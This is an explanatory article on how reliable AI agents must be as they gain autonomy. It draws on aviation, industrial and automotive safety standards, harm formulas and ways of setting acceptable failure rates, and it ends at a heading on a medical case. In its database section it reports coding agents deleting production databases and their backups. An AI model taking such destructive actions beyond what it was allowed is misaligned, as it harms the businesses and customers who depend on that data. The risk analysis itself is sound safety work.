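# How reliable AI systems must be as they are given more autonomy and higher-stakes decisions

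## The decision to be made and the quantities it turns on

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps to finish a task. Its tools might let it run code, send an email, issue a refund or change a record in a database. Software developers were the first to adopt agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions in the company's customer traffic from late 2025 and early 2026.

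Anyone who deploys an AI agent has to decide which kinds of action to delegate, meaning which ones the system may take without a person approving them first. A company might let an agent read customer records unsupervised but require an administrator to review every deletion. People tend to delegate more as they gain experience with a system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns that off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of their checking had moved from before each action to during the work.

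Whether it is wise to give an AI system more autonomy depends on how often it makes errors, how much work it does, how many of its errors someone stops or repairs, and how much harm the rest do. Public discussion is mostly about how often systems make errors.

### Reliability, error rate, exposure and consequence

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions, for a stated action, task or period. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt methods from industrial engineering and hold that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks the information to finish and hands the case to a person, and as a failure when it gets the right result through an action nobody authorised. Evidence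 can also stop being valid when the model, prompt or tools change, since the new configuration may behave differently from the one tested.

The error rate is the share of actions, answers or hours of operation in which the system goes wrong. It always needs a stated unit, because an agent that errs in 1% of its actions will err in far more than 1% of its tasks if each task takes dozens of actions. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, usually report the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that such an average counts a harmless formatting slip the same as a deleted file.

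An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, which is the number of actions, tasks, hours or miles that the system handles in a period. Public evidence about agents usually lacks exposure figures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. In 92 of them the system failed with no attacker involved, and in 87 of those 92 somebody suffered real harm. That proportion does not show how often agents do damage, because a harmless slip is much less likely to become public. Among generative systems that acted for themselves, 8% of the records for agents needing approval involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous ones. This gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of removing approval, because Kumar and colleagues do not know how many agents of either kind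 were running, and the two groups came to light in different ways. Many more of the autonomous systems' records describe events in actual use, where harm is common, while researchers' demonstrations rarely hurt anyone.

Consequence is the harm done by one error that is neither caught nor undone, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as money, hours of outage, lost records or injuries. An error in most agent actions would do little harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the almost one million actions in its sample were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Its own model classified the actions and could not always distinguish real ones from simulated ones.

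### The harm formula

Multiplying these quantities gives an estimate of the harm a system does in a year:

**yearly harm = exposure × error rate × share of errors neither caught nor undone × consequence**

Exposure and error rate have to share a unit, so that multiplying them gives the number of errors per year. The third factor removes the errors that a person or an automatic check stops in time, or that somebody later reverses. The fourth is the harm from each remaining error.

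Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in its first year and gets 1 in 100 wrong, making 10 errors. Staff catch or reverse nine of them, and the tenth costs the company $5,000. In the second year, a better model gets only 1 action in 1,000 wrong, so the company gives it a hundred times as much work. It now makes 100 errors in 100,000 actions. If staff still catch or reverse nine in ten, the remaining ten errors cost $50,000 at $5,000 each, which is ten times the first year's loss even though the error rate fell by a factor of ten.

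To keep harm level, the error rate would have had to fall a hundredfold to match the rise in exposure, or the staff would have had to stop 99 of every 100 errors. Even assuming that they still stop nine in ten is optimistic, because they have a hundred times as many actions to review. Harm can also grow while exposure and the error rate stay the same, if the company moves the agent from mailing lists to payroll.

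Delegation acts mainly on the third factor. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from a single automated decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) the probability that a failure turns into harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] the average severity of the harm. On their scale for who decides, 0 means that a human does, 0.5 that a human approves the system's choice, and 1 that the system decides alone. Multiplying their expression by the number of decisions in a year gives the harm formula above.

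They use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. They calculate that with kill switches and human approval of abnormal orders, the expected loss from the same faulty software would have been about $74 million. This figure depends on a guess that the extra controls would have cut the chance of harm after a failure to 15%. The calculation illustrates how the mechanism works, but it isn't an estimate of what Knight would have saved.

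Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure probability stays the same whatever the level of automation. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, drops that assumption. Dropping it seems right for agents, because the tools and permissions a company grants affect both how often the agent errs and what happens when it does. Neither version has been tested empirically. Each follows from the ordinary rules of probability once its terms are defined, but the numbers that go into it must be obtained separately.

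The general form of the harm formula goes back to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which splits the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A risk analysis in this sense is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding the results gives the expected loss. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) notes that the nuclear power industry and its American regulator, in particular, have used Kaplan and Garrick's definition.

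Kaplan and Garrick called the definition of risk as probability times consequence "misleading", because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The product is only the mean of that curve. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless credit them with the product of violation probability and severity, though they keep that score separate from their other measures so that averaging cannot hide a rare catastrophe. The harm formula is also an average. It works well for comparing options and finding the factor that matters most, but poorly where a single error could be ruinous.

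They also argued that no risk is acceptable on its own; people accept a risk for the benefits that come with it, after looking at the other options. A company deciding whether to let an agent act alone therefore has to compare that with what it would otherwise do. An employee doing the same job also makes mistakes, and having an employee approve each of the agent's actions takes time and will still miss some errors.

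### Counting in nines

Engineers often express high reliability in nines. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%. Counting nines helps because percentages near 100 look alike even when their failure rates differ greatly. Going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example, means 900 fewer failures in every million actions.

| Reliability per action | Number of nines | One failure in | Failures per million actions |
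|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Each move down a row removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, but the effort required can vary greatly from row to row. This is why developers of self-driving cars talk of a "march of nines".

Whether a failure rate in the table is acceptable depends on the exposure, meaning how many actions the system takes over a given period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes a similar point about legal definitions of risk. The same AI harm looks improbable if the event is defined as one interaction, and much more probable if it is defined as any interaction during the year. The bottom row of the table gives a rate of one failure in a million actions. A system that takes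 200,000 actions a year at that rate has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in the year, assuming that failures are independent.

### An agent that changes customer databases

Those 200,000 actions come from a hypothetical company that uses an agent to change its customer databases. The agent merges duplicate records, corrects addresses, removes closed accounts and moves tables into new formats. It runs 10,000 of these jobs a year. Each job contains 20 risky actions, which are actions that could destroy data if the agent got them wrong, such as a deletion whose filter matches too many customers. Reading a record is not a risky action. The yearly exposure is therefore 200,000 risky actions. An error is a risky action that deletes, overwrites or corrupts data that the job gave no reason to touch.

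An administrator currently approves every risky action, and the company wants to know whether it can stop requiring this. At half a minute per approval, stopping would save almost 1,700 hours a year, roughly one person's full-time work. But an agent with 99.99% reliability per action (four nines) would make about 20 errors a year, and one with 99.999% (five nines) would make about two. The harm from 20 errors would depend on whether anyone notices them and whether the data can be recovered.

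Companies have already had this problem. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases. In July 2025 an agent on the software-building platform Replit deleted the production database (the live one, which customers depend on) of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building. In February 2026 a coding agent destroyed the production database of DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots. Two months later another coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses, and the backups stored beside it. All three recovered their data from a source the agent could not reach. The first used Replit's own rollback, the second a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally, and the third the hosting provider's backups.

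PocketOS suffered more than 30 hours of disruption, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Although the provider restored the data, the lost working time could not be recovered, so the harm formula has to count it as a separate consequence.

Kaya and colleagues also tested how much recovery depends on preparation. They scripted 22 typical mistakes, many from real incidents, and ran them on four database systems with no AI involved. Where they had set up the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation, it restored all the protected rows that the mistakes had destroyed. The scripts were the same with and without the backup, so the error rate did not affect the result. A company can greatly reduce its yearly harm without improving its agent, provided the agent cannot reach the backups.

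For this company, harm means the results of honest mistakes, where the agent attempts its assigned job and gets it wrong. This excludes cases where outsiders trick the agent into deleting data or where the agent pursues goals its owners do not share. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude attacks and the question of whether a system has the right values from their measurements. An error rate from testing predicts errors at work only if the system behaves the same way in both settings, and a system with its own aims might not.

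The company first sets a tolerable failure rate, the highest rate of harmful failures that those responsible will accept. It then measures the agent's errors per action, converts them into failures per job, and estimates how many of those failures its staff and backups will catch or undo. If it can show that the rate of remaining failures is below the tolerable rate, it can extend the agent's autonomy in stages, checking at each stage that reliability improves at least as fast as the agent's workload grows.

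## The failure rates that aviation, industrial and automotive standards require

The company with the database agent might hope to copy a failure rate from the standards for aviation, industrial control or car making. Under these standards, engineers first work out how much harm a failure could do, and the more severe the harm, the rarer the failure must be. The standards express this requirement as a rate or a level. Most of the rates apply only to hardware that breaks. Software comes under separate rules about how developers build and check it, and the standards for AI mostly follow the same approach.

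### Aviation: a limit for each class of severity

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains how a manufacturer can comply with the agency's rule on the systems of large civil airplanes. The manufacturer lists the airplane's failure conditions, which are situations that one or more failures or errors could cause, such as a complete loss of braking. It then puts each condition in one of five classes according to the effect on the airplane, the crew and other people. The class sets the highest acceptable probability of the condition per flight hour.

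| Class | Typical effect | FAA's term for the permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
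| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

Starting from minor failures, the permitted rate falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity, which adds two nines to the required reliability. The limits are order-of-magnitude values. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit because data on component failures are imprecise. The European regulator, EASA, uses the same classes and values in its guidance.

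The rate is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times the condition is expected to occur across all airplanes of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Some failures matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. For these, the FAA applies the limit to each flight, regardless of its length, so that hours of harmless cruising don't make the risk look smaller. The company in the example would similarly understate its agent's error rate if it divided errors by all the agent's actions, including reading records, instead of only the risky ones.

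The FAA requires a low rate for catastrophic conditions and also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause one, however unlikely that failure is. It treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent.

Designers therefore usually reach 10⁻⁹ by combining components that are each much less reliable. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present and a second component fails 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, which multiply to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the second component failed ten times as often, the hidden fault would have to be ten times rarer to keep the same result. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. At PocketOS, one mistake destroyed both the database and its backups, which was a single failure by the FAA's definition.

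### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ began with British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that airplane systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore required that Concorde's systems cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

Checking that total meant adding up every hazard on the airplane, which the regulators found impractical. In their later general requirements they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

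**10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour**

A manufacturer could now check each condition separately. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, EASA's predecessor, used the same reasoning in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, arguing that new designs should be no more dangerous than earlier aircraft had been.

The derivation of the 10⁻⁹ figure is rough. "Tolerable" meant no worse than the accident rate of the time, and the figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. An airplane with 300 such conditions, each at its limit, would have three times the intended total. The FAA defends the values because airplanes designed under them, along with the ban on catastrophic single failures, have proved acceptably safe. It adds that the values are not accident-rate goals. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

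A limit on failures per flight hour allows more accidents per year as a fleet flies more. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total. A single catastrophic failure condition at its limit would be expected about once in 330 years, and 100 such conditions would together be expected to cause about three accidents a decade. If the fleet doubled, the expected number of accidents would double too, even though every airplane would still be within the limit.

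The severity classes also depend on how the crew responds to a failure. The FAA does not quantify the probability of crew error because it considers such estimates infeasible. The analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly if they can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that could push the nose down. Boeing classed its unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" condition because it assumed pilots would promptly correct it. The function relied on a single sensor. It activated wrongly on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response followed industry guidelines but were incorrect. Anyone who treats an AI system's errors as mild because a person will catch them makes the same kind of assumption.

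### Industrial control: failures per demand and per hour

Outside aviation, the most general standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (current edition 2010). It applies to safety functions in any industry, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

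Each level has two different numerical targets, and the choice between them depends on how often the function has to act. In low demand mode it acts no more than once a year. In high demand mode it acts more often, and in continuous mode it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives a household smoke alarm as an example of low demand. The sensor is always on, but it may never have to sound the alarm for a fire. The two sets of targets are:

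| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

People often confuse the two columns. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions*, for instance, labels the per-demand figures as failures per hour. The mistake matters because the columns differ by a factor of 10,000. A shutdown system that fails in 1 of every 2,000 emergencies meets SIL 3, but a continuously running system that fails dangerously once every 2,000 hours, or about four times a year, is far too unreliable even for SIL 1.

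For a function that has to act once a year, the limits in the two columns correspond to roughly the same frequency of accidents, because the factor of 10,000 between them is close to the number of hours in a year, 8,760. If such a function fails 1 time in 10,000, it will let through one accident in 10,000 years on average. A continuous function that fails at 10⁻⁸ per hour will fail about once in 11,400 years.

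The standard leaves the choice of level to people who know the application. One method starts from the highest accident rate that those responsible will tolerate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the formula for low demand mode:

**permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year**

The formula converts a tolerable accident rate into a requirement for a piece of equipment. It does not help with choosing the tolerable rate.

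### From hazard to target: an AI system that runs a chemical reactor

Suppose an AI system controls the temperature and feed of a chemical reactor. If it makes a bad enough mistake, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. A separate shutdown system, built from conventional electronics, watches the pressure and cuts the feed when it gets too high. The engineers want to know how reliable the shutdown system must be.

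They estimate that the AI system will make such a mistake once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. The plant's owners decide they can tolerate one burst vessel in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The shutdown system may therefore fail in at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005 of emergencies, or 1 in 2,000. That falls in the SIL 3 row of the low demand column.

They could also fit a relief valve that opens by itself at high pressure and fails 1 time in 100. The vessel would then burst only if both the valve and the shutdown system failed, so the shutdown system could fail in up to 0.0005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.05 of emergencies, which requires only SIL 1. The calculation assumes that no single event, such as a maintenance mistake that affects the valve and the pressure sensor, disables both the valve and the shutdown system.

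Improving the AI system would lower the requirement on the shutdown system only to a limited extent, because HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not let a plant claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour (about one in 11 years) for a control system that was not built as a safety system. With no relief valve, claiming that rate would lower the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Further improvements to the AI system would not lower it again unless the engineers could justify the AI system itself as a safety system.

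HSE also assigns a failure rate to human intervention, which the FAA declines to do. It typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action in 1 of 10 emergencies, or at best 1 in 100 if the alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good. If an operator replaced the shutdown system in the example, the target could not be met, even with the AI system at its best permitted rate. These figures are for a trained operator responding to a rare alarm. An administrator who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day has a different task and may do better or worse.

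### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses levels from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. It measures how commonly the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone, and E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
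- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. It measures whether drivers and others can avoid the harm. At C2 at least 90% of them can, and at C3 fewer than 90% can.

"Exposure" has a narrower meaning here than in the harm formula.

The standard sets out the levels in a table, but engineers can get the same result by adding the three digits, provided that none is zero. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A sudden loss of steering on a fast road might rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D.

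The level then sets a target rate for random hardware failures that would defeat the safety function. The target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for level D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for levels C and B, though it is only a recommendation for B. Level A has no target. Level D also requires the design to prevent or control at least 99% of the hardware faults that could be dangerous on their own.

Car makers have to meet these targets across very large fleets. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours. Across that fleet, each safety function at the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour would have four dangerous hardware failures a year.

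Controllability has a direct parallel in delegation. Suppose a fault is rated S3 and E4, and at least 90% of drivers could bring the car to a safe stop. Controllability is then rated C2, and the total of 9 requires level C. In a car with no driver, the rating rises to C3 unless a passenger or another road user can avoid the harm. At C3, the same fault requires level D, although it is no more frequent or severe. In the harm formula, removing the person increases the share of errors that nobody catches.

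### Why the numbers do not apply to software

All these hourly rates are based on random failure. Nobody can predict when a valve will stick or a chip will burn out, but engineers can measure how often it happens across thousands of similar parts, and they can fit a spare to protect against it. Software does not wear out, but it fails whenever conditions expose a mistake in its requirements, design or code. Identical copies running side by side will then fail together.

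HSE therefore recommends redundancy and fault detection to protect against random hardware failures, and a well-managed development process and diverse technology to protect against design mistakes. The FAA also defines the two separately. It classes a design mistake as an "error", which may cause a failure but does not itself count as one.

Manufacturers can look for design mistakes in simple systems by testing every possible state, but complex software has too many states for that. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which means planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes. These activities must be more rigorous when the possible harm is worse.

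DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, contains the detailed rules for aviation software. It has five levels, and the worst failure condition the software could contribute to determines which one applies.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

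The objectives concern evidence about the development process. For example, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At level A, they must also show that their tests exercise each condition in every decision in the code and that each condition can change that decision's outcome by itself. For many objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

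DO-178C does not claim that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, although Level A is often taken to mean this. It warns against deriving any failure rate from a software level. Regulators rely on rigorous development partly because testing cannot practically show rates that low.

This approach has a good record in civil aviation, but it mainly checks that software meets its requirements, so it offers less protection when the requirements are wrong. The 737 MAX function worked as specified, and the mistakes were in the specification and the assumptions about pilots.

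AI models fit neither category well. Like other software, they do not wear out, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so having a second copy check the first protects much less than adding a second valve. But a model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, and developers cannot trace each of them to a requirement. The program that runs a neural network can be short, and testing it on a few inputs may run every line of code while showing almost nothing about how the model will respond to other inputs.

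People can measure an AI model's error rate on a stated set of tasks. The rate is useful, but it depends on the tasks. A valve's failure rate also depends on its conditions, but engineers usually know which conditions matter and can measure them. A small change in wording may affect how often a language model errs, and nobody has a full list of such changes.

The company in the example would therefore be wrong to adopt 10⁻⁹ as its agent's permitted error rate. At 200,000 risky actions a year, that would mean one error in 5,000 years. Aviation does not apply that standard to its own software, and few databases would justify it. The company can still copy the method by classifying the harm, setting a stricter limit for worse harm, and making sure that no single failure can cause the worst harm.

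### What standards ask of AI components

Standards for AI generally call for developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, to show that its training and test data represent those conditions, and to argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the main standards sets a general maximum failure rate for AI models.

Car makers have the most complete set of standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system does not recognise a pedestrian in an unusual posture. Developers look for situations that make the system behave dangerously, reduce the risk from those they find, and gather evidence that few remain undiscovered. They set their own criterion for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components in vehicles and adds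 requirements for managing data sets and monitoring the system in use. It is a publicly available specification, which means it has not been through ISO's full process for an international standard.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists hazards and questions that the argument must address, and requires developers to keep checking whether their assumptions hold once the product is in use. It sets no minimum performance level, which lets it apply to new technology but makes the result depend heavily on the judgement and independence of whoever assesses the case.

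Aviation has moved more slowly. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on ARP6983/ED-324, a development process for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in late 2025. The draft covers models whose training ends before certification and excludes those that continue to learn in service.

EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and AI that acts with little or no human involvement. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI and invited comments until February 2026.

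In industrial control, the third edition of IEC 61508 will be the first to address AI in its scope. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's record of the new edition (2026) still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The AI material is modest, and IEC describes it as a clarification of scope with references to guidance elsewhere.

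That guidance sorts AI technology into three classes, which ISO and IEC set out in technical report TR 5469 in 2024. Developers can build and check class I AI under existing safety standards. Class II AI does not fully fit those standards, but developers can identify the properties it needs and use extra methods to achieve them. For class III, no such properties and methods are known.

According to BSI's draft scope for the new edition, IEC 61508 will apply to class I software without extra requirements, and to class II software with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft makes no such provision for class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

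A general-purpose language model would be hard to place in class I or II, because its developers cannot yet specify and verify everything that makes its answers safe. A plant could still use one to control the reactor in the example if a conventional shutdown system limits the damage the model can do. The safety case would then depend on the shutdown system, and the model would need no SIL of its own.

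## Choosing a target where no standard gives a number

No standard sets an acceptable failure rate for an agent that changes customer databases, so the company has to choose one. It could require the agent to do at least as well as the person who does the job now. It could start from the most risk that any affected person should have to bear. Or it could keep improving the agent until further improvement costs more than the harm it prevents. These methods can lead to very different targets for the same agent.

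### Matching the person who does the job now

A human baseline is easy to explain, and a system that meets it should leave people no worse off on average. Setting the baseline requires an estimate of how often people fail. For driving, researchers can divide deaths by miles driven. For office work, auditors can redo a random sample of cases and count the mistakes.

*Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough estimate for driving. The United States has around one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. The figure of 100 is a guess, and readers raised the more serious objection that a driver can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. Engineers have also designed roads and cars so that mistakes are less likely to kill. The estimate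 therefore describes how rarely errors kill after these protections, and drivers err far more often than that. Comparing it with a model's uncorrected error rate makes the model look worse than it is.

The baseline also depends on which humans it includes. The average for all drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose such drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. A system that only matched the average would then crash 45% more often per mile than an attentive driver.

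Britain has proposed the higher bar. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, lists three standards that the country's law reform bodies had considered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. The department chose the first. It argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and that requiring one would delay vehicles that could already prevent crashes. Some respondents to its 2025 call for evidence objected that the standard is unambitious given what the vehicles can do. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

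The right target depends partly on who the system replaces. A robotaxi that replaces professional drivers, who are rarely drunk, has to beat a better safety record than one that replaces drunk people driving themselves home.

A system that does better than humans on average can still do worse than them in particular situations. Waymo's figures show that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after three of them entered a closed construction zone.

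### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer than human-driven ones. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group judged risks from human-driven cars and the other judged the same risks from self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of frequencies, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". For the same share of each group to accept the risk of death, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

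Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and found an average ratio of 5.5 for deaths, compared with 4.7 in China. For crashes that only damaged property, the ratio was 3.5 in both countries. The absolute answers are harder to use as targets. Half the Korean respondents said they would accept at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death from human-driven cars, but Koreans kept driving even though the actual risk was more than eight times that.

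Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a similar pattern in a British survey of 1,000 people in December 2024. Only 3.7% would use a vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 36.8% for an equally safe vehicle, 56.5% for a slightly safer one, and about three-quarters for a much safer one.

These answers are about imagined vehicles, and people may not judge real ones by their statistics. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants described good driving mostly in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. They often assumed that a careful driver would have avoided the crashes the researchers described.

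The argument for admitting vehicles that are only slightly safer than average is that people remain exposed to human drivers while regulators wait for a fivefold improvement. Liu, Wang and Vincent answer that crashes by such vehicles could turn the public against using them, so that fewer lives are saved in the end. The disagreement is about how the public would react, which a survey of hypothetical choices cannot settle.

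### Limiting the risk to each person

Britain's HSE starts from the person at risk. Its 1992 document on nuclear power stations defined three regions of risk, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended them to other industries. The guideline boundaries are yearly chances of death for an individual:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
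| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

In the middle region, whoever creates the risk must take every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For scale, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at work below 1 in 100,000.

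The bands protect people whose high risk an average would hide, and they can be used where no human does the job now. But they do not limit the total number of deaths. If each of 60 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death a year, about 60 will still die each year. The bands also cover only the risk of death, and regulators have not agreed on an equivalent for lost money or data.

The European Union has a similar figure for fully automated vehicles. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with similar human-driven transport. The limit is partly a human baseline too, because the Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches,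 trucks and cars. An amendment in March 2026 left the limit unchanged.

If American drivers average 30 miles an hour, their rate of one death per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, three times the European limit. If an automated car just met that limit, someone who rode in it for an hour a day would face a yearly risk of death of at most about 1 in 27,000, even if every death were that of a passenger riding alone. That risk is in HSE's middle region, so HSE's approach would require further precautions wherever reasonably practicable.

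### Stopping when the next nine costs too much

The third method compares the cost of making the system more reliable with the monetary value of the harm this would prevent. Each added nine of reliability can prevent only a tenth as much harm as the one before, so if the cost of a nine stays the same or rises, the next one will eventually cost more than the harm it would prevent.

Suppose each unrecovered data loss costs the database company $20,000 in staff time and compensation. With 200,000 risky actions a year, the sums are:

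| Unrecovered losses per action | Losses per year | Yearly harm | Harm the next nine would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 20 | $400,000 | $360,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | $4,000 | $3,600 |

If each nine costs $100,000 a year in engineering, testing and better backups, the company should pay to get from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ and stop there.

This method makes the trade-off explicit and allows a loose target for a trivial use. However, whoever does the calculation may not bear the losses, and the company will undercount its customers' losses unless it pays for them. HSE's test of gross disproportion corrects for this by giving harm extra weight. If the company counted each dollar of harm three times, preventing $36,000 of harm would be worth $108,000, enough to justify paying for the next nine after all. The method also requires a price for each kind of harm, which is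 hardest to defend for injury or death.

### A medical case: renewing prescriptions in Utah

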